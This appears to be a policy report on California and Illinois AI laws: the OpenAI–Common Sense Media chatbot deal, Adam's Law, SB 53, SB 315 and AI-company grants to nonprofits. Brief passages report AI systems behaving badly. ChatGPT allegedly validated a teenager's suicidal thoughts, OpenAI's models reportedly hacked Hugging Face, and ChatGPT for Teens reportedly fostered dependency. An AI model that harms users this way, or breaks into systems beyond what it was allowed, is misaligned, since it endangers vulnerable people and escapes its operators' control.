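- assess risks to children every year and submit to independent audits, with the results going to the state attorney general

The attorney general could investigate companies and seek financial penalties.

OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, had moved a long way from its December proposal, especially on outside audits, which it now supported. TechNet, a technology trade group, had told legislators that an early draft of SB 243 required such audits and that its authors removed the requirement after hearing from the industry.

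Common Sense Media gave up the school phone ban, which was a minor concession. California already required school districts to adopt policies limiting or prohibiting phones by July 2026, and the ban had little to do with chatbots. Its other concessions were more serious. The joint measure no longer barred minors from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, and instead required safeguards against it. The measure also left enforcement to the attorney general, whereas AB 1064 would have let harmed children and their parents sue.

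### Why they agreed

OpenAI stood to gain from a partner that parents, voters and legislators trust. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told KQED that building trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI needed that trust because families had sued it over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Other families had filed similar suits.

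Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said that competing measures would have confused voters and that he would use any route that led to a law. His group's polling found overwhelming support for stronger protections, so he might well have won a vote. But OpenAI could have far outspent him, and if he had narrowly lost to its measure, he would have been left with roughly the law he already had.

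The two organisations had worked together before the 2026 deal. In January 2024 they announced a partnership to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for families and teachers, and to pick out family-friendly chatbots in OpenAI's online store. Later that year they released a free course on ChatGPT for teachers. Common Sense Media still spent much of 2025 promoting a bill that OpenAI's lobbyists were fighting, which weakens the suspicion that the 2026 deal resulted from their earlier partnership.

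### Objections from other child-safety groups

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, which had both sponsored AI bills in the state, soon sent legislators a letter opposing the measure. John Bennett, who runs CITED, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Common Sense Media had left out the child and consumer groups that had been lobbying alongside it for strong laws.

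The groups also objected that the measure's text protected children only from "severe harms", under a definition that left out mental and emotional distress, and that it would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in California law. Distress is the most likely harm from a chatbot that acts like a friend, so this was a serious gap if the groups read the definition correctly. When KQED asked about these points, Common Sense Media did not address them and replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, which could have been true even if every criticism was right.

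Bennett also worried that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure after voters passed it, even though the technology was changing quickly. An early version would have been even harder to change. CalMatters reported in January that the measure would amend the state constitution and needed 874,641 signatures, and Padilla objected that a constitutional amendment would be too hard to revise. LAist later reported that the measure needed 546,651 signatures, the number for an ordinary statute, so the sponsors seem to have dropped the constitutional amendment.

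Bennett also found Steyer's tactics puzzling. He said advocates usually propose something very strong and let legislators bargain it down, but Common Sense Media had compromised with the industry before the legislature began.

By March a wider coalition was asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) said the measure limited families' ability to sue, and noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition told OpenAI. This objection is too simple, because Common Sense Media said it wrote the measure, and companies often know things about their products that legislators need to hear. The complaint about lawsuits was much stronger, since OpenAI was supporting limits on a kind of claim it was then facing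 in court.

Business groups disliked the ballot route too. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce told senators that the legislature was where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". Responding to the deal in January, Bauer-Kahan said she was pleased to see the two sides join forces but that the legislature's role was unchanged.

Common Sense Media met its critics in February, and the sponsors put the measure on hold. It did not appear on the November ballot.

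### The coalition that did not mention OpenAI

OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the campaign's political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the committee's only funder. There is no public evidence that OpenAI paid Common Sense Media for agreeing to the deal.

After the sponsors put the measure on hold, the committee's consultants began asking child-safety nonprofits to endorse a list of principles for legislation. Organisers at several nonprofits told the San Francisco Standard that they were shocked to learn of OpenAI's role, Futurism reported. At least two groups left the coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeated one nonprofit leader's description of "a very grimy feeling". The company Mysterium VPN, summarising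 the Standard's findings on its blog, wrote that the body of the emails to nonprofits did not mention OpenAI. It added that the emails named legislators' offices as collaborators, but that those legislators said they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

OpenAI had disclosed the funding to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form dated 22 January, gives the committee's full name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked the committee up in California's campaign records could have found this. The principles were also vague and fairly uncontroversial, so a group could have endorsed them even knowing that OpenAI was paying.

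The filing is a good defence against a charge of illegality, but it doesn't adequately answer the nonprofits' complaint. A small charity that receives an email from a coalition of parents will not usually search campaign records before replying. Legislators value the charity's endorsement because they assume it is independent, so the charity risks its reputation if they later learn that a chatbot company organised the appeal. The consultants could have avoided this by disclosing the company's role in the email.

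The episode is more damaging to OpenAI than Leading the Future's covert campaigns because OpenAI itself paid for this committee. OpenAI also failed to meet the standard it had set for its critics. Ann O'Leary, who signed the state form, had asked another group to name its funders a year earlier and accused the company's opponents of dodging the question. There is no public evidence of whether Common Sense Media knew what the emails left out.

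### From the ballot measure to Adam's Law

Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks built on the joint measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0. It approved the Assembly's amendments by the same margin on 31 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. The law's final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

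| Subject | Joint measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Estimate users' ages and protect those under 18 | Determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by their devices, or give everyone the main child protections |
| Emotional dependency | No emotional manipulation, simulated romance or claims to be human | Reasonable measures against simulated romance, claims of sentience, encouraging emotional reliance and excessive flattery |
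| Advertising and data | No ads targeted at children; no sale of data without parental consent | No ads targeted with a child's personal information; no sale of that information at all; labelled ads related to the chat allowed |
| Audits | Independent audits reported to the attorney general | An independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, with a summary for the attorney general |
| State enforcement | Investigations and penalties by the attorney general | Penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
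| Families' right to sue | Dropped | Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over the main safety duties |

Adam's Law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. The school phone ban did not return.

The right to sue was the critics' biggest gain, but it has limits. A family that sues over emotional harm must show serious distress, and only public prosecutors can enforce the audit rules and the ban on selling children's data. Legislators also specified that the law's duties do not replace those under other laws. This addressed the fear that the industry would be exempt from existing protections, and families can still bring the kind of claim the Raines brought.

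### The last two months of bargaining

The Assembly committee listed Common Sense Media as a supporter for its hearing on 1 July, along with Encode, which wanted the bill to be stronger. The committee did not list OpenAI. O'Leary, by then OpenAI's vice president of global policy, negotiated with the bill's authors. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". A source called some of the talks intense but would not identify the hardest points.

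The final law is easier on companies than the July text. The July bill required annual audits, with full reports to the attorney general. Under the final law, the attorney general needs a reason to request a full report, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Legislators also removed punitive damages, which courts add to punish serious wrongdoing. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had objected to both the audits and the punitive damages, so OpenAI may not be solely responsible for the changes.

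A change to the rules on chatbots' memory looks more like OpenAI's work. The July version of the bill would have made companies delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Under the final law, memory of past chats is still off by default for younger children, but a company can leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if effective safeguards are in place. OpenAI specifically praised this part of the bill in its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), arguing that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns in a teenager's chats. That is plausible, but memory also makes a chatbot seem more like a friend who knows the child.

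Legislators also weakened the rule on warning parents. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the final text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must try to tell a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. One good reason to let companies choose is that some children are in danger from their parents, but a company may also choose the crisis line because it is easier.

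Other changes went against the companies. A teachers' union and parents' groups had asked for clearer limits on simulated intimacy, and the final law's limits cover romantic interest, claims of a special relationship with the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The law also requires push notifications to be off by default at all hours, while the July text required this for only part of the day.

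Anthropic got a partial exemption from the law. Forlini reported that the company negotiated its way out because it does not allow users under 18, which overstates the exemption. Most of the duties apply only to companies that admit children, but a company that excludes them must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. The exemption is reasonable if the age checks work, because a rule about children's default settings has no purpose on a service without children.

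OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill. Its list of the provisions it backed included age checks, audits and limits on advertising, but not families' right to sue or the default time limits. It also credited itself with "leadership" on the joint measure, which Common Sense Media said it had written.

### A comparison with the Paris charter

In November 2026 OpenAI signed the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation. It also pledged $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children, as it announced in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The researchers control their conclusions and may publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

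These terms are clearer than those of the California deal. OpenAI announced the amount itself, and the researchers' freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions is an explicit condition. No written agreement between OpenAI and Common Sense Media is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made promises to each other about spending or public criticism. But the charter is voluntary, and parents cannot sue a company for breaking it, whereas the California deal led to an enforceable law.

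### How each side did

Judging by the final law and their 2025 ballot measures, OpenAI conceded far more than Common Sense Media did. OpenAI had proposed little beyond existing law, but it ended up supporting a bill with independent audits, advertising limits, default time limits and a new right for families to sue.

Common Sense Media gave up the main idea of AB 1064, which was to ban chatbots for children based on what the chatbots could do. Under Adam's Law, a company can offer children a chatbot that is capable of serious harm as long as it takes reasonable measures to prevent the harm, so a terrible conversation alone does not prove a violation. Probably no law could have passed in 2026 without this concession, because Newsom had vetoed the ban and nothing suggests he had changed his mind. In exchange, Common Sense Media got a much broader set of duties than AB 1064 contained.

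The deal was therefore closer to compromise than to co-optation. As far as outsiders can tell, Common Sense Media kept its independence. When it announced the deal, it said companion chatbots were unsafe for anyone under 18, and in July it supported SB 1119, when the bill was stricter on audits and damages and OpenAI had not endorsed it. The deal's faults were in how the sponsors treated other groups. Common Sense Media left its allies out of the talks, and OpenAI's consultants recruited nonprofits without telling them plainly who was paying.

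It is hard to say how much the deal contributed to the law. When he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom had promised to work on a new bill, and the critics deserve much of the credit for moving the issue back to the legislature, where families regained the right to sue. But the joint measure gave legislators a framework that the largest chatbot company had already accepted, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to fight a bill so similar to its own proposal. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's bill in 2025, but a year later the company asked Newsom to sign a broader one.

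The main duties do not begin until July 2027. In its letter, OpenAI cited ChatGPT for Teens, its version for users aged 13 to 17, as proof that it was already providing such protections. Six weeks later, a watchdog reported that the product still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting, behaved like an always-available friend and lacked several promised safety features (Maxwell, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*).

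## Companies and safety advocates supporting the same AI bills

OpenAI and Common Sense Media negotiated their deal on chatbots in private. AI companies and safety groups have also supported the same bills without any known deal between them. The clearest examples are California's SB 53 in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic endorsed both before they passed. OpenAI asked California to excuse companies like itself from state safety requirements, but endorsed a stricter law in Illinois nine months later.

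### Drafting, endorsing and not opposing

A company that helps draft a bill has the most influence over it, because it can shape the wording before opponents see it. A company that endorses a bill tells legislators it can live with the rules, which helps advocates most while the rest of the industry is still calling the bill unworkable. An endorsement helps much less once the bill is almost certain to pass, since the company is only accepting a law it can't stop. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, endorsed SB 315 only after both houses had passed it.

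A company that says it "did not oppose" a bill may have had no objection, or it may have left a trade association to object or asked for changes in private. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that opponents of SB 53 complained mostly in the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener, rather than in opinion articles.

The amendments a company asks for are better evidence of its position than its public statements. The timing of its support also matters. A company may sincerely praise a bill after legislators have removed the strictest parts, and its support can affect the vote only if it comes beforehand.

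### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose and campaign for it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, becoming the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED.

Anthropic (2025) explained that SB 53 would write into law what it and several competitors already did voluntarily, such as publishing their safety frameworks. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic therefore expected to change little to comply, so supporting the bill required little sacrifice. Its support was still useful to the sponsors, who could answer complaints about the burden by pointing to a company that backed the bill and would have to comply with it.

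Anthropic's endorsement also came late. Legislators had already narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. A few days before the endorsement, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised Wiener's previous bill, told Transformer he was about 75% confident that SB 53 would be law by the end of the month.

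Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, and there was a real chance he would veto this one too, so a company's support might still have influenced him.

Anthropic also asked for the law to go further by requiring more detail about companies' safety tests and letting regulators update the rules as the technology changed. Legislators had just removed a limited version of that power, which would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. But Anthropic's list of improvements did not include the audits, which would have checked whether companies were keeping their safety promises.

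### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, Lehane (2025) recommended that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, or a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53, but it concerned requirements for frontier developers that California was then considering and that SB 53 contained.

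OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code. It had also committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test its models for national security risks. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could therefore have met the state's requirements through arrangements it had already made or announced.

Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that require sensitive information. But SB 53 did not require California to test models, and a company could let CAISI test its models without publishing a safety plan or reporting any incident to the state. The European code overlaps more with SB 53, as Lehane pointed out, but California's attorney general cannot enforce the code.

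Jason Kwon's later statement that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 is defensible only in a formal sense. The Assembly committee's summary listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups, including TechNet, as opposed unless the bill was amended. It did not list OpenAI in either group. But OpenAI had asked for a change that would have spared it most of the bill's duties, which is much closer to opposing a bill unless amended than to being neutral. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the law.

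In a statement quoted by thezvi, Lehane claimed afterwards that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonising state and federal standards. His claim has some basis, because the bill lets California's emergency services office designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet specified conditions. This is far narrower than what Lehane had asked for, since a state office makes the decision and a company cannot qualify just by signing an agreement.

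### OpenAI's change of position in Illinois

In early 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes. It covered cases in which a model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if someone had used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the bill would have protected developers unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing that.

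Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". In April Anthropic said it opposed SB 3444, which one of its lobbyists called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that the Secure AI Project had backed from the start.

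OpenAI changed sides in mid-May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability protection. She said that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 as a step towards common safety standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about liability for an endorsement, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

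This is hard to believe, because limiting liability was the most important thing the bill did, and its sponsor in the legislature had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". An OpenAI spokesperson had praised the bill's approach in April, when reporters were asking specifically about liability. The company may have been careless, but it then took about a month to correct the impression.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the new version of SB 3261. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to pay independent auditors to check their compliance every year. Legislators had removed similar audit requirements from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, had complained that AI companies "grade their own homework". He told Transformer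 it was "very good that two frontier model companies are endorsing third-party audits".

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore still pass. SB 3261 had also made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Transformer described SB 315 as focused on catastrophic risks, so OpenAI, which families were suing over children's deaths, may not have had to accept that liability provision.

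SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), although several technology trade groups had opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, surrounded by legislators and advocates (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Illinois cities cannot make their own rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

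### Why OpenAI changed its mind

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI asks Newsom to accept federal or European arrangements as compliance |
| April 2026 | Anthropic opposes the Illinois liability bill and backs SB 3261 |
| April–May 2026 | OpenAI's employees object to its support for the liability bill |
| Mid-May 2026 | OpenAI disowns the liability protection and endorses SB 315 |
| 27 May 2026 | SB 315 clears the Illinois legislature |
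| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |

Advocates and law professors probably influenced OpenAI more by making its first position embarrassing than by persuading it that audits were a good idea. Safety groups had been asking for audits since at least 2025, and OpenAI is not known to have endorsed them in any earlier state safety bill for frontier models. The public embarrassment was new in April 2026. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

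Employees also deserve some credit. OpenAI stopped supporting SB 3444, the liability bill, within weeks of their complaints, Transformer reported. Staff pressure was also pushing the company to distance itself from Leading the Future during that period. Reporters, academics and a competitor were criticising SB 3444 too, so it is impossible to isolate the employees' effect. Their objections better explain why OpenAI abandoned that bill than why it chose to support a much stronger one.

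Competition with Anthropic helps explain why OpenAI endorsed the stronger bill. By mid-April Anthropic was supporting that bill and criticising OpenAI's, which made OpenAI look like the less responsible company. OpenAI could remove the contrast by endorsing the same bill. Doing so probably did OpenAI little harm, since Anthropic was willing to accept the bill too and the law applies only to the largest developers. That limited scope also makes a wish to burden small competitors a poor explanation for OpenAI's endorsement.

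OpenAI may also have feared stricter or conflicting rules. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so supporting it meant giving up influence over the bill that might pass. Lehane told WIRED in May that the company's policy was now to seek a series of similar state laws. Those laws were meant to lead to the overriding federal law that OpenAI requested in its June policy agenda.

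In 2026 OpenAI wanted one set of rules across the country, as it had in its 2025 letter. In 2025 it hoped to get there by having California accept federal arrangements, and in 2026 by having the states pass matching laws until Congress replaced them. The main change was how strict a law it would accept.

The Secure AI Project supported SB 315 but had a different plan for Congress. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Wisor said that safety advocates would not accept "a weak deal on federal preemption" (a federal law overriding state ones) and would have more bargaining power once states had stronger laws. OpenAI and the advocates could therefore both support the Illinois bill and still oppose each other later if Congress considered a weaker federal law.

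The Hugging Face incident came too late to explain the change in Illinois, but it probably explains OpenAI's request to California in August. The company wanted SB 53 to require developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors. The moat would be a problem mainly if California extended the rules to smaller companies, which Lehane had argued in 2025 should be exempt.

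### Cooperation and hostility at the same time

The groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 gained little from its change of position in Illinois. The Secure AI Project is not known to have received a subpoena. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not publicly apologised to Encode or The Midas Project, and it is not known to have worked with either on a bill. OpenAI and Encode both supported Adam's Law, but separately. A lawyer from another subpoenaed group now represents organisations suing OpenAI.

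OpenAI now praises SB 53 but is not known to have retracted its defence of subpoenaing Encode's records on the bill. Its lawyers served the subpoena in the same month that Lehane told Newsom the company would be excited to consider being the first to sign a "California Approach" to safety. In April 2026 Lehane publicly criticised "doomers" while OpenAI supported the liability bill, and in May the company joined a safety group in supporting SB 315.

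So the company was both cooperative and hostile within the same few months, and Lehane was involved in both. Anthropic is not known to have been similarly hostile to these advocacy groups, but it also had less reason to be, because they were campaigning for bills it was willing to support.

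## Company grants to civil-society groups

In July 2025, a few weeks before its lawyers subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, OpenAI promised $50 million to other nonprofits. AI companies and their foundations now give money to orchestras, newsrooms, medical charities, a teachers' union and political groups. Most of these grants pay for something useful. A grant can still affect who speaks in a policy fight and how freely, although no AI company is known to have told a recipient what to say about AI.

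### Influence without instructions

| Effect | How it works | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company funds groups that agree with it or have no view, so they can afford to do more than its critics | Critics win grants less often than similar applicants who have never criticised the company |
| Self-censorship | A group avoids criticism to protect a grant it has or hopes for | Emails or drafts in which staff soften a statement because of the donor |
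| Dependence | A group could not pay its staff without the donor | One donor supplies much of the budget, or cuts off a group that criticised it |
| Borrowed credibility | Officials trust the company more because respected groups work with it | The company cites its recipients to officials, or recipients support it without disclosing the money |

Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to detect, since the usual result is a letter that nobody signed.

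### Research on corporate foundations

The best general evidence comes from *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), a study of the charitable foundations of large American companies. It used lobbying reports to find the subjects each company cared about, and committee lists to find which members of Congress dealt with them. When a member's committees became more relevant to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant as a comparable charity without one.

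The economists also estimated how much corporate charity was political. They assumed that all donations from companies' political action committees (PACs) to candidates were political. Charitable giving responded to committee assignments 6.3% as strongly as PAC giving did, so they estimated that 6.3% of corporate charity was political. In 2014 that would have been about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what the PACs gave. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If a committee seat increased the value of PAC donations twice as much as the value of charitable ones, the political share would be 12.6%. The study did not measure what the companies got in return.

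A later study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the disputes over AI. It examined comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. Agencies must consider such comments, and officials may rely on nonprofits as a check on what companies tell them. The study matched comments from 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits with tax records of grants from corporate foundations.

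A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money that year or the year before. The economists compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, so a long-standing shared interest cannot explain the result. When they also allowed for changes in how active each organisation was, the increase was 46%, and grants made just after the comments showed no such link. The chance that any one pair would comment on the same rule averaged only 0.175% a year, but companies fund many nonprofits. For about 10% of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

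The nonprofits' wording also moved closer to the donor's after a grant, but only by about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much comments normally vary), and the statistical support was weak. To check that recipients were not using the donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor, the economists also tested whether grants were linked to how closely the donor's and recipients' comments matched in tone, and found no link. The study therefore has much better evidence that grants brought nonprofits into a debate than that grants changed their positions.

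Agencies paid more attention to companies whose recent grant recipients had also commented. An agency's published explanation of its final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to such a company's comment. Agencies that often name commenters also mentioned these companies about a third more often. Accounting for lobbying spending did not change the results. However, a closer match in the explanation does not show that the rule itself changed, and a company that cares strongly about a rule may also be campaigning in ways the economists could not observe.

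Bertrand and colleagues suggest that nonprofits may be selling their comments, or that companies may be paying to amplify nonprofits that already agree with them. The second explanation is more innocent, but an official who doesn't know about the grant could still mistake the comment for independent support.

Some of the collected cases are much less innocent. The NAACP's Florida conference received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light, and in 2014 sent the state's regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. Its director later said that the conference had to support the utilities in return for the money. The coal company Peabody stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised coal to the federal environmental agency, explaining, "We only give money to our friends". A national body of children's dentists had called soft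 drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but began to call the evidence "unclear" after Coca-Cola's foundation gave it $1 million with no formal conditions.

Such cases become public because they are scandalous, so they don't show how often grants have this effect. The statistics may not apply to AI either, because they cover federal rulemaking up to 2016, while most fights over AI have taken place in state legislatures. The economists also found signs that research and policy groups were harder to sway than other nonprofits, though that result was only marginally significant.

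### OpenAI's People-First AI Fund

OpenAI's main grant programme, a $50 million fund, grew out of its restructuring. In 2025 the company convened a Nonprofit Commission to advise on its charitable work. The commission held listening sessions with more than 100 organisations and 500 people "representing over 7 million Americans", according to OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025). The 7 million must refer to the participants' combined reach, not the number of people consulted. OpenAI created the fund in response to the sessions. The sessions also allowed OpenAI to present its charitable plans as shaped by communities while two attorneys general were deciding whether the restructuring was in the public interest. Nothing public shows that the sessions influenced either decision.

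The timing gave nonprofits a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI took applications from 8 September to 8 October 2025, completed its restructuring on 28 October and announced the first grants in December. So nearly 3,000 organisations were waiting to hear whether OpenAI would fund them in the last weeks when an objection to the restructuring could have mattered. Many were community charities, like some of the groups that had petitioned California's attorney general in April. A charity considering joining the petitioners might have decided to wait. No applicant is known to have said it did so, and most probably never planned to take a position.

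The first grants came to $40.5 million for 208 groups, or about $195,000 each. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final choices, Newsday reported. Few recipients worked mainly on technology. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh, for example, received $90,000, equal to 10% of its annual budget. The remaining $9.5 million went largely to health groups, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, including Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. In October 2026 the Foundation gave another $50 million to 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C., as it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

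Most recipients can spend the grant money as they like and do not have to use OpenAI's products. Groups that pass the money on to others have separate terms and must spend it on the fund's chosen subjects.

Other rules keep out some of OpenAI's most persistent critics. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* limits most grants to charities with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, and the Midas Project fell far below that minimum. Groups with 501(c)(4) status cannot apply. The fund also rejects programmes housed within larger institutions, including university centres and think tanks. These rules have ordinary administrative reasons and exclude thousands of organisations that have never mentioned OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of an attempt to avoid critics. But they mean the fund does little for groups that scrutinise AI companies.

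The published criteria neither forbid recipients from criticising OpenAI nor guarantee their right to do so. Any such clause would be in the grant agreement. OpenAI's past agreements with departing employees restricted criticism of the company, so nonprofits have good reason to read their grant agreements closely.

Grants to newsrooms are more delicate than grants to orchestras because newsrooms report on OpenAI. The 2026 recipients include Honolulu Civil Beat and the American Journalism Project, which supports a network of local newsrooms. OpenAI also pledged $10 million to a newsroom programme at the Lenfest Institute, up to half of it in software credits (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program*). Credits can create dependence more easily than cash because a newsroom that builds its archive search on a free product has to start paying or rebuild the search when the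 credits run out.

### The OpenAI Foundation's larger giving

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI and its rights to more shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly $25 in grants for every $100,000 of assets, although the Foundation had held the stake in its new form for only two months. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

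Some of the largest known grants are for science. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million for public health and biology datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write that they expect the datasets to help AI find new treatments. These grants are very unlikely to be a way to quiet OpenAI's critics. But the Foundation also introduced a programme for civil society and philanthropy in August. If it gave away 1% of its holdings in a year, that would be more than 30 times the 2026 People-First fund. Many American charities would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the Foundation, nearly all of whose directors are also directors of OpenAI.

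### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic's largest known gifts to an advocacy group went to Public First Action, which it wants to succeed politically. It gave the group $20 million in February (Anthropic, 2026) and announced another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026). The group's priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips and opposition to overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic holds similar views, and its choice to fund a like-minded group is enough to explain the match, even if it gave the group no instructions.

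Anthropic required Public First Action to use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and barred it from using them to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) nevertheless described the first gift as support for candidates. The headline is wrong about the terms, but the gift can still help candidates indirectly. Public First Action is tied to two super PACs, and once Anthropic pays for its educational work, the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

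Public First Action depends on Anthropic less than its reputation suggests. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter. Anthropic's July gift could have raised that share to about 40% if nobody else gave in the meantime. As a 501(c)(4), the group doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether the rest of the money came from people with ties to Anthropic.

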